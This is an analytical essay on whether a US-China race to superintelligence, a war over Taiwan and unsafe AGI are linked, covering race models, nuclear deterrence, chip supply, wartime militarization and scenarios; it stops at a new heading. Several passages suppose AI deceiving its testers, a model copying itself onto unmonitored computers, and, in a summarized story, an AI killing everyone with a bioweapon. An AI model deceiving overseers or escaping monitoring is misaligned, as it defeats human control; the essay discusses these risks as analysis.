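The difficulty of controlling ASI depends on how AI actually develops, while the risk of a preventive war depends on what Chinese leaders *expect*. The worse the leaders' judgment, the weaker this source of correlation is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that ASI is decisive. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 50% if ASI is decisive and 10% if it is not, that the chance of war is 40% if Chinese leaders think it is decisive and 10% if they do not, and that nothing else connects the two. If the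 leaders are always right, the chance of both disasters is 6.7%. If they are just as likely to believe that ASI is decisive but their belief is unrelated to the truth, the chance is 4.2%, the same as for independent risks.

Formal models can also obscure the connection. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two states that each choose between racing to ASI and pausing. The model sets the size of the winner's advantage separately from the harm from losing control, and racing always carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, however large the advantage.

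If two states are evenly matched, the prize is winner-takes-all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that a state whose rival is racing should pause only if losing control would do at least about nine times as much harm as a safe win would do good. If a decisive prize brought a 30% risk instead, and racing gave the same gain in speed, that multiple would fall to about three. The researchers leave the effects of differing beliefs to future work.

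Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes from AGI and say that these rest on different enough assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. But by their own description, two of the five, a preventive war and the misuse of AGI to dominate the world, depend on the idea that AGI would be decisive. Anyone who rejects that idea should consider both catastrophes less likely. They acknowledge that the likelihoods of some of the dangers may move in opposite directions. For example, good news about controlling AGI would make an AI takeover less likely but could make it more likely that someone uses AGI to seize power.

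### Whether ASI could cancel nuclear deterrence

James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike challenge the assumption on which the rest of the Manhattan Trap depends. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, share many of these doubts. They told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would probably not win any meaningful victory. Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire back if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

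They also doubt that being able to disarm a rival would bring political control. The United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons but did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. It later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to much weaker opponents.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. But if AI did most of the engineering, a country with a large lead in AI might cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. It could then afford vast numbers of interceptors in space, and satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

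Pimpale's own evidence suggests a smaller saving. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research, development and administration make up 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require large savings on manufacturing and components. China would also have to stay far behind for years while the United States built all this. As things stand, China would get similar AI, and perhaps similar savings, within months.

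A temporary weakness is easier to imagine. Winter-Levy thinks the crucial question is whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened countries can adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that adaptation can be slow. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Governments can disperse mobile launchers or deploy decoys much sooner, but a sudden advance might still leave a country exposed for a while.

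Tan's model shows how much depends on whether a country that loses the race can still retaliate. In the AGI race, it cannot. If launching an AGI costs 10 and is 80% likely to succeed, any prize worth more than 12.5 is enough to make a player launch, however terrible a failure would be. Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff in which waiting is safe. With the same cost and odds, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

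(10 + 20% × D) / 80%

where D is the harm from a failed strike. If D is 500, the prize must be worth more than 137.5. If D is 5,000, it must be worth more than 1,262.5. So if Fearon is right, fear of retaliation would still restrain both countries.

Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that people who speculate about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. This is a good reason not to be sure either way about whether deterrence would survive.

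Fearon's argument does not justify racing. If ASI could not cancel China's deterrent, China would have much less reason to attack, but the United States would also have much less to gain from winning the race. Fearon reaches a conclusion close to Katzke and Futerman's from the opposite direction. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he writes that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, it would make little sense to race for it, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power.

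### Slow gains, stolen models and other motives

A military advantage might build up gradually as AI spreads through factories and armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 even though no single step would be decisive. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance.

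Katzke and Futerman accept that one country could pull ahead gradually, but think it unlikely, because the benefits would spread across borders and rivals would see what was coming early enough to steal the technology or attack. A slow path would reduce the danger of unsafe AI more than the danger of war, since engineers would have longer to learn how to control each new system, but Chinese leaders would also have longer to decide whether to attack. Pimpale's scenario would give them that time too, because nobody could hide thousands of new interceptors in orbit. Winter-Levy notes that a rival might never notice if AI made the United States much better at analyzing intelligence it already collected. A sudden, hidden advance like this would be hard to prevent by attacking.

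Timing is a real difficulty for the claim that the dangers rise together. China would need warning to launch a preventive attack, but AI is hardest to control when it advances too fast for anyone to react. Both conditions could hold if the data centers take years to build and AI capabilities leap only at the end. But Chinese leaders would then have to foresee the leap, and be confident enough to risk a war over it, while the AI in those data centers was still fairly ordinary.

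Katzke and Futerman think espionage creates a dilemma for the United States. If China can steal the research, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to attack. Strict security could also slow the project by driving away talented researchers. The choice is less stark than they suggest, because theft is a matter of degree. China might steal enough to feel safe but still fall somewhat behind because it has fewer chips. That peace would be fragile, because China's leaders wouldn't know what their spies had missed.

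Katzke and Futerman may also be too quick to say that the United States would have no reason to race if its rivals did not understand what ASI could do. It might want the military advantage for its own sake, or fear that China would understand later. Beijing's disbelief would protect the United States for a time, but that disbelief could end abruptly once an intelligence explosion was visibly under way. American officials might also end it by repeatedly announcing a race for dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues fear that China could start to race if that story takes hold.

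Finally, many people want to move fast for reasons other than a decisive military advantage. AI companies want customers, and governments want economic growth and better weapons. In 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought most American politicians wanted a general lead in technology, which they did not consider a race to ASI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish economic competition from a race, because it has no end point and a country that falls behind can catch up.

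The Manhattan Trap gives such people no reason to slow down. Commercial pressure could still rush them into building unsafe AGI, but China would have less reason to start a war over it. Chinese leaders cannot easily tell these motives apart, though. A company might build a huge data center to sell coding assistants, and a later government could use the same chips to train a superintelligence.

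## Whether a war would slow AI development or militarize it

A war over Taiwan would probably stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips, which would slow AI development. But the chips already in data centers would still work, and governments at war would have strong reasons to take control of them. The overall effect on the chance of unsafe AGI depends heavily on how close AGI is when the war starts.

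### Replacing Taiwan's chips

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on AI forecasting, argues that a conflict would almost certainly slow AI development. It cites one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that global microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The 20-month figure is for catching up with a single company, and a rival that matched TSMC's technology might still need many more factories to match its output. The 15-year figure dates from about 2022 and covers Taiwan's whole chip industry. It is an informal judgment that allows for trillions of dollars of investment and for the time to build factories, make the tools that go in them, and relearn what Taiwanese engineers know. The essay complained that existing discussions of a war's effect on AI were more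 than two years old, and asked experts to model the effect properly.

The true delay probably lies between these estimates. Nvidia would have to outbid other customers for space in Samsung's and Intel's factories, some of which would already be promised to others. Its engineers would then have to redesign each processor for a different manufacturing process, make new masks (the plates that carry the circuit patterns), and adjust production until enough of the chips worked. Nvidia could do this for some of its chips within a year or two. Replacing the full volume would take new factories, and investors might hesitate to pay for them without knowing whether the war would soon spread or end.

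TSMC's plants in Arizona show how long it takes to build a chip factory. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first plant was increasing production and earning a profit by July 2026, after five years of construction. TSMC plans to start installing equipment in a third plant in September 2027. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that TSMC expects the second plant to produce more advanced chips in volume in the second half of 2027. TSMC began building the fifth plant on December 4 and has not said when it will open.

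*TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC has now committed $265 billion to the United States. If war came in 2027, the United States would still have only one TSMC plant in full production and another just starting. By 2030 it might have three or four, but most of TSMC's advanced capacity would still be in Taiwan. The Arizona plants also depend on Taiwanese engineers and suppliers, so they might run badly if a war cut off that support.

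A war over Taiwan could also hurt chipmakers elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* describes a scenario in which an invasion also cripples the South Korean chip industry by disrupting its supply chains, leaving China as the world's largest chipmaker. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory in AI processors, so in that scenario Nvidia could not finish many processors even if it found another factory to make them.

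China's own factories would be harder to cut off without bombing them. The best reliable process at SMIC, its leading foundry, is one to two generations behind TSMC's, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026). Older chips make AI more expensive but not impossible. In a Bristol AI Safety Centre study of Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason thought that training a leading model on them might cost 10 to 20 times as much, or less. A government at war might be willing to pay that.

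A war would also damage the economy that pays for AI. In September 2026 Raymond Greene, who heads Washington's unofficial embassy in Taipei, said that a conflict could cost more than World War II, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the buildout. Those companies would have to cut back in a deep recession. But $1 trillion is only about 3% of the US economy, and at the height of World War II the United States devoted more than a third of its output to the war. Washington could fund AI if it wanted to, though a shortage of chips would limit what it could buy for a few years.

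### How long the existing chips could last

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of about 16 million was operating, and that the total stock had tripled during the year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026.

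Most of these chips are new, so they would not wear out soon after a war began. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. If the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly four years, 96% of the computing power would remain one year after the supply stopped, about 86% after two years and 62% after three. The rest would wear out during the fourth year, though in a shortage owners would try hard to keep old chips running longer.

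Developers can also make progress without more chips by finding more efficient ways to train and run models. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Suppose AGI needs 56 times as much effective compute as the leading developer has when the war starts. At prewar rates, compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and AGI is two years away. All the numbers in this example are invented except the growth rate of compute.

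If the war stops the supply of chips, efficiency is the only thing that keeps growing. The number of years until AGI is then

years = log(56 / k) / log(g)

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency and k is any one-time increase in the number of chips the developer can use.

| After the war starts | Years until AGI | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep arriving as before | 2.0 | 0 |
| No new chips, efficiency triples each year | 3.7 | 1.7 |
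| No new chips, efficiency doubles each year | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Developer gets four times the chips, efficiency triples | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Developer gets four times the chips, efficiency doubles | 3.8 | 1.8 |

A government might be able to give one developer four times as many chips, which would eliminate most of the delay in the faster case. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the US government took two-thirds of that for a single project, the project would have nearly half the world's compute, or about four times OpenAI's share.

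This would be painful, because businesses and hospitals rely on some of those chips and advertising pays for many of them. The chips are also of several designs and spread across many buildings, so engineers could not simply combine them into one machine. But a smaller increase would also help, and doubling the number of chips would cut the delay in the faster case from 1.7 years to about one. OpenAI could nearly double its research compute without taking anyone else's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, and it could close its products or ration them.

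Efficiency might improve more slowly without new chips, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require computing power. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. New chips also bring improvements that raw computing power doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A country limited to its old chips would miss much of that extra gain.

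AI systems are also doing more of the research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. The estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Both figures are very uncertain, and METR found a speedup of only 1.4 times when it counted models from all developers.

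Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A war over Taiwan could create one, since AI systems doing research run on the same scarce chips as the experiments they design. But if those systems kept getting better at choosing experiments, the same number of chips would produce more progress than in 2022, when people first estimated the delay a war would cause.

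A loss of Taiwanese chips would not necessarily help China catch up either. China has received only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the United States got no new chips and China expanded its stock by 50% a year from its own factories, China would need almost five years to match the American stock. If China doubled its stock every year, it would need nearly three. Either would take longer if the United States still got chips from Arizona. The United States would also stop selling chips to China and try harder to prevent smuggling.

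### What governments would do with them

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives the president broad powers over private companies, including the power to make them put military orders ahead of all other work. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon instead labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The government was willing to go that far before a war with Iran, so it would probably go much further in a war with China.

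An AI company under military orders might have to work in greater secrecy. Even in peacetime, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. A government that feared Chinese spies might forbid even that, or keep outside evaluators away.

War would also change what is lost by delaying a model. Suppose a new model could find weaknesses in the networks that Chinese forces used to aim their missiles, but had also tried to deceive its testers. The company would lose some sales by spending two months on the problem in peacetime, but in wartime officials might believe that the same delay would lead to the loss of an aircraft carrier and its crew of 5,000. They could decide to use the model at once with a few extra safeguards, and that might be the right decision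 for that model. The danger would grow as they made the same decision about more capable models.

Armed forces have their own reasons for caution, because commanders don't want weapons that attack their own troops. That gives them an incentive to fix failures that show up quickly, but much less incentive to look for a hidden flaw in a planning system that has so far given excellent advice.

Both sides would probably let machines make more decisions. Lawfare described China's military as working hard to integrate AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and simulated battles. Taiwan has further to go. Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, reviewed nearly 50 articles on AI from the island's military journals and its defense ministry's think tank. Taiwanese experts worried about poor data, a lack of skilled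 people, and the risk that each service would build systems to different specifications. A war could remove some of the bureaucracy, but it would not quickly produce good data or trained officers.

A war over Taiwan would soon halt talks between the United States and China on AI safety. China canceled several channels for military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The two countries agreed to restore them only in November 2023. The AI hotline that the United States began to work toward in September 2026 would be most useful during a war over Taiwan, but China might well refuse to answer it then.

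Governments might still decide that AGI is a distraction. In 1942 German officials concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave priority to weapons they could use sooner. If American officials thought AGI was ten years away, they would put AI companies to work on drones, code-breaking and logistics, and AGI research would lose people and chips. Officials would be much more likely to start an emergency AGI project if they thought they could finish it in a year.

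### What earlier wars did to research

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of wartime research that continued after its original reason was gone. The United States and Britain began it largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned this, the only scientist to do so on grounds of conscience. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that the staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

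This is good evidence that a project can continue after a race is over. By then the United States had spent most of the project's roughly $2 billion and had tens of thousands of people working on it, and few of the project's leaders wanted to stop just before they found out whether it worked. But the country was still at war with Japan, so this history does not show that the project would have continued at the same speed in peacetime. An AGI project that began during a war over Taiwan could lose its urgency after a ceasefire, although China, unlike defeated Germany, would remain a rival.

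In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the American research effort in World War II. The office spent more than $500 million on over 2,000 contracts for work on radar, electronics, medicine and other subjects. Gross and Sampat found that this spending created clusters of high-tech industry whose effects lasted until at least the 1970s, and that it permanently shifted American invention toward the technologies the office had funded.

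If this happened with AI, a war of a few months could influence for decades which systems companies built. Researchers who had spent the war on autonomous weapons would have the data, contacts and experience to continue. But the wartime agency expanded research with money, which Washington could raise quickly. An AI program would also need scarce chips, so more military research would leave less compute for other research.

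Secrecy had more mixed effects. During World War II, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Gross found that these orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but held back later inventions that would have built on it. Companies moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy could therefore delay AGI and make its flaws harder for outsiders to find.

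The war in Ukraine created a demand for AI-guided drones that suppliers could not quickly meet. Jamming cuts the radio link between small drones and their pilots, so both armies have a strong reason to let drones steer themselves at the end of their flight. Kateryna Bondar (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Yet only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 used AI guidance. After three years of fighting, suppliers still had to make the systems cheap and reliable.

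The war in Ukraine is weak evidence of how a war over Taiwan would affect AGI development. A drone that can follow a truck runs a small program on a cheap chip, and the companies closest to AGI are in countries that were not fighting. Their progress depended on chips from Taiwan, which kept arriving throughout the war.

The American war with Iran in 2026 is a closer comparison, because it involved one of the most advanced models. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Washington Post, the Pentagon's Maven system used Claude to help suggest and rank targets, shortly after the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The military kept using Claude despite the order because replacing it in the middle of a war would have been inconvenient.

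The number of targets does not show how much AI contributed, because American planners had been preparing for such a war for years. There is also little sign that the war changed how companies trained their next models. The war does show that an army will use a general-purpose model in combat once one is available and useful. To support the larger claim that war makes AGI less safe, researchers would need evidence that the fighting led developers to shorten tests or weaken their controls.

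### Slower progress can still be more dangerous

A war could both slow AI development and make it more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI developers make 100 units of progress in a peaceful year, 10 of them military, and do 20 units of safety work. In the first year of a war, chip shortages cut total progress to 60 units, but 30 of those are military, and safety work falls to 6 units. Total progress has fallen by 40%, while military progress has tripled and safety work per unit of progress has halved.

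The chance of unsafe AGI over a given period is the chance that AGI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it is unsafe if it does:

P(unsafe AGI) = P(AGI) × P(unsafe | AGI)

A war could make AGI less likely by reducing the supply of chips, but it could also rush developers and so make any AGI they build more likely to be unsafe. Suppose that in peacetime there is an 80% chance of AGI within ten years and a 25% chance that it would be unsafe if built, so the chance of unsafe AGI is 20%. If a war cut the chance of AGI to 60%, the overall risk would fall unless the chance that AGI would be unsafe if built rose above about 33%. If the war cut the chance of AGI to 40%, that threshold would be 50%.

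The formula can be used to check claims that a war would greatly increase the danger. The earlier example of a causal link supposed that war raised the chance of unsafe AGI from 20% to 50%. If a war left only a 60% chance of AGI, five out of six AGIs would have to be unsafe for the chance of unsafe AGI to reach 50%. That is possible if war ends nearly all serious testing, but advocates of the link would have to defend that assumption. A rise from 20% to 25% or 30% is easier to believe.

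The choice of a ten-year period also matters. A two-year delay greatly reduces the chance of AGI within the next three years, but it may hardly change the chance within 20. Over the longer period, the war would reduce the risk only if the delay made AGI safer.

### Blockades, wars and settlements

The next table applies the formula to different kinds of conflict. The probabilities are invented, and cover the ten years after the conflict starts.

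| | Chance of AGI | Chance it is unsafe | Chance of unsafe AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Blockade of a few months | 76% | 30% | 23% |
| Short war that ruins the chip plants | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Long war | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Settlement that shares chips | 85% | 30% | 26% |

A blockade could slow AI development only a little because it might leave the chip plants intact. The plants would have to shut down when Taiwan's imported fuel ran short. If ships returned after three months, TSMC could start up again, and AI developers would have lost three months of new chips plus the time needed to restart production. The US government might still treat AI chips as military supplies and give the armed forces first claim on them. It could do that within days and would be unlikely to reverse the policy as soon as the blockade ended.

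A war that lasted six weeks could interrupt the supply of chips for years. Either side might destroy the plants, or Taiwan might disable them itself. Yadav and Reason thought that Taiwan was unlikely to blow them up, but that it could sabotage a few vital machines or components. The plants use lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which might not work properly for even a day without constant attention. Meanwhile the two governments might become less hostile, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, setting up a hotline and signing a treaty limiting nuclear tests within a year.

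A long war would prolong the pressure to use AI and put existing chips at risk. The 86 AI data center sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and an enemy could hack or sabotage many of them or attack their power lines. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if leaders came to see AGI as a military matter during the war, there would be attacks on chip plants and data centers, assassinations, secret government projects and little room for safety research. It adds that the two countries might sabotage each other badly enough to delay AGI significantly.

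If China disabled the Arizona plants and the United States retaliated against Chinese ones, production of advanced chips might nearly stop. The United States would then have the advantage because it has the largest stock. That would give China an unusually strong reason to attack American data centers and the United States a strong reason to finish its AGI before China could.

Finally, the two sides might settle before anyone destroyed the chip plants. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Chinese pressure on Taiwan's air and sea traffic cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Buyers backed by a Chinese state fund then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if the sale goes through. In a less extreme settlement, Washington might loosen its export controls or let China have some of TSMC's or ASML's technology.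 American leaders who didn't take AGI seriously might consider this a small concession for peace.

Such a deal would prevent a terrible war, but AI developers would keep getting chips and China would get more of them, shrinking the American lead in compute. Yadav and Reason warned that Western developers might take more risks if China seemed competitive in advanced AI, and that Chinese developers with plenty of chips might advance too fast for their own regulators. But Chinese leaders who could buy chips freely would have less reason to fear an American monopoly on AGI. The table's 26% is based on the assumption that the closer race would add more risk than this reassurance would remove. Someone who believed the opposite could reasonably put the risk below 20%.

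### When a delay would make AGI safer

Extra time helps if people use it to learn how to control AGI. If a war stopped the supply of chips for two years, a scientist studying why a model deceived its testers would no longer have to start again with a new model every few months. Companies that could not train bigger models might also have more reason to make their current ones reliable.

But in a chip shortage, safety researchers would also have to compete with the military and paying customers for data centers, and officials could find it easier to cancel an experiment on AI deception than one on missile defense. Governments might also assign the best safety researchers to military work, or stop them from sharing their findings with colleagues abroad. If safety effort fell to a quarter of its usual level, a two-year delay would produce only as much safety work as six normal months.

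The end of the shortage could also be dangerous. If efficiency tripled each year for three years, developers would get 27 times as much from each chip as when the war began. Once new factories started delivering chips in large numbers, developers could quickly make up some of the progress the war had delayed and train models far more capable than any they had studied.

A war would be most likely to reduce the danger if it came while AGI was many years away, ruined the chip plants, and ended before governments took over AI development. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues for a decent chance of war before either government takes AGI seriously. A war would be most likely to increase the danger if developers already had nearly all the chips they needed and officials believed that AGI could decide the outcome.

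During 2026, AI has moved toward the more dangerous case, in which a war over Taiwan would not slow its development much. Developers have far more chips than they did when people first estimated the delay from losing TSMC, and their models now do much of the work of improving the next ones. A war would still delay AGI considerably if reaching it takes several more years of rapid growth in compute. But if it takes only one more year, most of the chips that will train AGI may already be in American data centers, and losing Taiwan's factories would do little to stop it.

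## Scenarios and forecasts in which both disasters occur

A war over Taiwan and unsafe AGI could occur together in several ways. The race to AGI could cause the war, and the war could then push a government to use AGI too soon. A war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, and leaders could then turn to AI to win it. A failure or sudden breakthrough in AI could start a crisis over Taiwan. Or general hostility between Washington and Beijing could cause both disasters separately. The order determines what anyone could still do to prevent the second disaster once the first had begun.

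### The race causes the war

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known story about a race to superintelligence. In the story, China falls behind because it lacks compute. It sends all the new chips it can make, or smuggle out of Taiwan, to one site with about a tenth of the world's AI compute. In 2027 China steals the best model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and stays only a few months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the company has to decide whether to slow down.

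Taiwan is mainly a source of chips in this story. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that China's leaders contemplate an invasion or blockade only because of the American lead in compute. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, the US government spreads its AI throughout the military, and the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. China's superintelligence is out of control by then, and the Americans give it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

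Both endings therefore include unsafe AGI, and neither includes a war over Taiwan. Yet *AI 2027* concludes that a race to ASI will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". A version that ended in war might go as follows. Beijing learns that an American company has automated most of its research and expects a decisive lead within a year. China blockades Taiwan to cut off the company's supply of new chips. American warships escort merchant ships through the blockade, someone opens fire, and the fighting spreads. Washington takes control of the company and orders it to use its newest model for cyberattacks, although it has failed some of its tests. The model then copies itself onto unmonitored computers.

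The best time to stop this is before Beijing decides to act. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries restrain themselves and reassure each other, so that neither expects the other's superintelligence to subjugate it. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a mathematical model of the race, and finds that they could give both countries a reason to cooperate. In Tan's model, however, a shared danger deters neither player once each expects the other to launch, so such cooperation would have to start early.

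The governments would have another chance to de-escalate during the blockade. The German Marshall Fund (2026) asked experts to consider a conflict in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's major ports and American warships escort commercial vessels through. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die in incidents at sea and in the air before both sides agree to de-escalate. The fund chose that ending in advance, so it is not evidence that a real quarantine would end so well, but it is a reminder that governments can step back after people have died.

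*An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* (2025), a blogger's story about AI and the island, puts the chance of a negotiated agreement without casualties at 25%. The blogger thought even the story was probably too hopeful about the wisdom of American and Chinese leaders. One alternative is a war in which the United States does little more for Taiwan than it has done for Ukraine. Such a war would be terrible for Taiwan, but Washington would have much less reason to rush to deploy an untested model, because no American ships would be at risk.

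Once American forces were fighting, the last chance to avoid an AI disaster as well would be for someone at the company or in the Pentagon to withhold a model that commanders wanted.

A detailed story like this is easy to picture, but each added step makes it less likely. If it has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole sequence has only about a 3% chance. The total chance of both disasters is higher than that of any one story, because many other sequences would lead to the same result.

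### The war starts for other reasons

Most explanations of why China might attack Taiwan do not mention AGI. Lawfare cites the Taiwanese public's growing rejection of unification, China's rapid military modernization and doubts about whether the United States would fight. *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, from the London research institute IISS, describes three ways a war could start. China could blockade the island during a political transition at home, invade at a time of political uncertainty when Washington and Taipei have grown very close, or bombard Taiwan after the military balance has shifted clearly in China's favor.

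Chanu and Clark (2025), in *The 2027 PLA Centenary Celebration*, thought an invasion by 2027 was unlikely but considered a quarantine followed by a blockade a likely scenario. They said their assessment could change if Xi Jinping's control over the Communist Party weakened, a pro-independence movement featured in Taiwan's 2028 election campaign, or Taiwan decided to join AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

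Suppose the election campaign leads Beijing to impose a quarantine on Taiwan. A collision kills several sailors, the quarantine becomes a blockade, and the US Navy intervenes. Months later, with both fleets badly damaged, an AI company tells the White House that its unreleased model could locate Chinese missile launchers. The president, who had dismissed AGI as hype, orders an emergency program to build it.

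Reassuring Beijing about American AI would not have prevented this war. But people would have longer to prevent the second disaster, because an emergency program takes time to set up. In the German Marshall Fund's other scenario, China starts a major war with missile strikes on Taiwan's military and on American forces in Japan and Guam, and is defeated after several months. A war that short could end before an American emergency program produced anything.

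After failing to take Taiwan in such a war, however, Beijing might start an emergency AI program of its own. Diplomats could try to include limits on AI in the ceasefire. They would be more likely to succeed if somebody had worked out the terms beforehand, since negotiators would also be arguing about prisoners, sanctions and Taiwan's future.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that most AI forecasts overlook a war over Taiwan. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, did not mention a possible conflict in its overall forecasts of when AGI would arrive. In another scenario the essay cites, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only because the United States has launched cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. It is strange to predict AI progress year by year into the 2030s and assume that nothing else could start a war in that time.

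The complaint is weaker if AGI is close. The essay concedes that people confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give its argument less weight. Governments are also starting to pay attention to AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, although Chinese AI developers did not orient their work around it as Silicon Valley does. If that continues, leaders will probably have thought about AGI before a war begins and could turn to it within days.

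Some scenarios of this kind also end too soon. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is an amateur attempt to predict what would happen if a war destroyed Taiwan's chip plants in March or November 2026. Both dates have passed without such a war. It estimated that the leading American developer had about nine times as much compute as its Chinese rival in May 2025, and expected the ratio to fall to about seven by January 2026. If a war then stopped the supply of chips, AGI might not arrive in 2027. But a complete scenario would have to continue into 2028 and 2029, when the United States and China would still be hostile and would have better software to run on their old chips.

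### An AI failure or breakthrough starts the crisis

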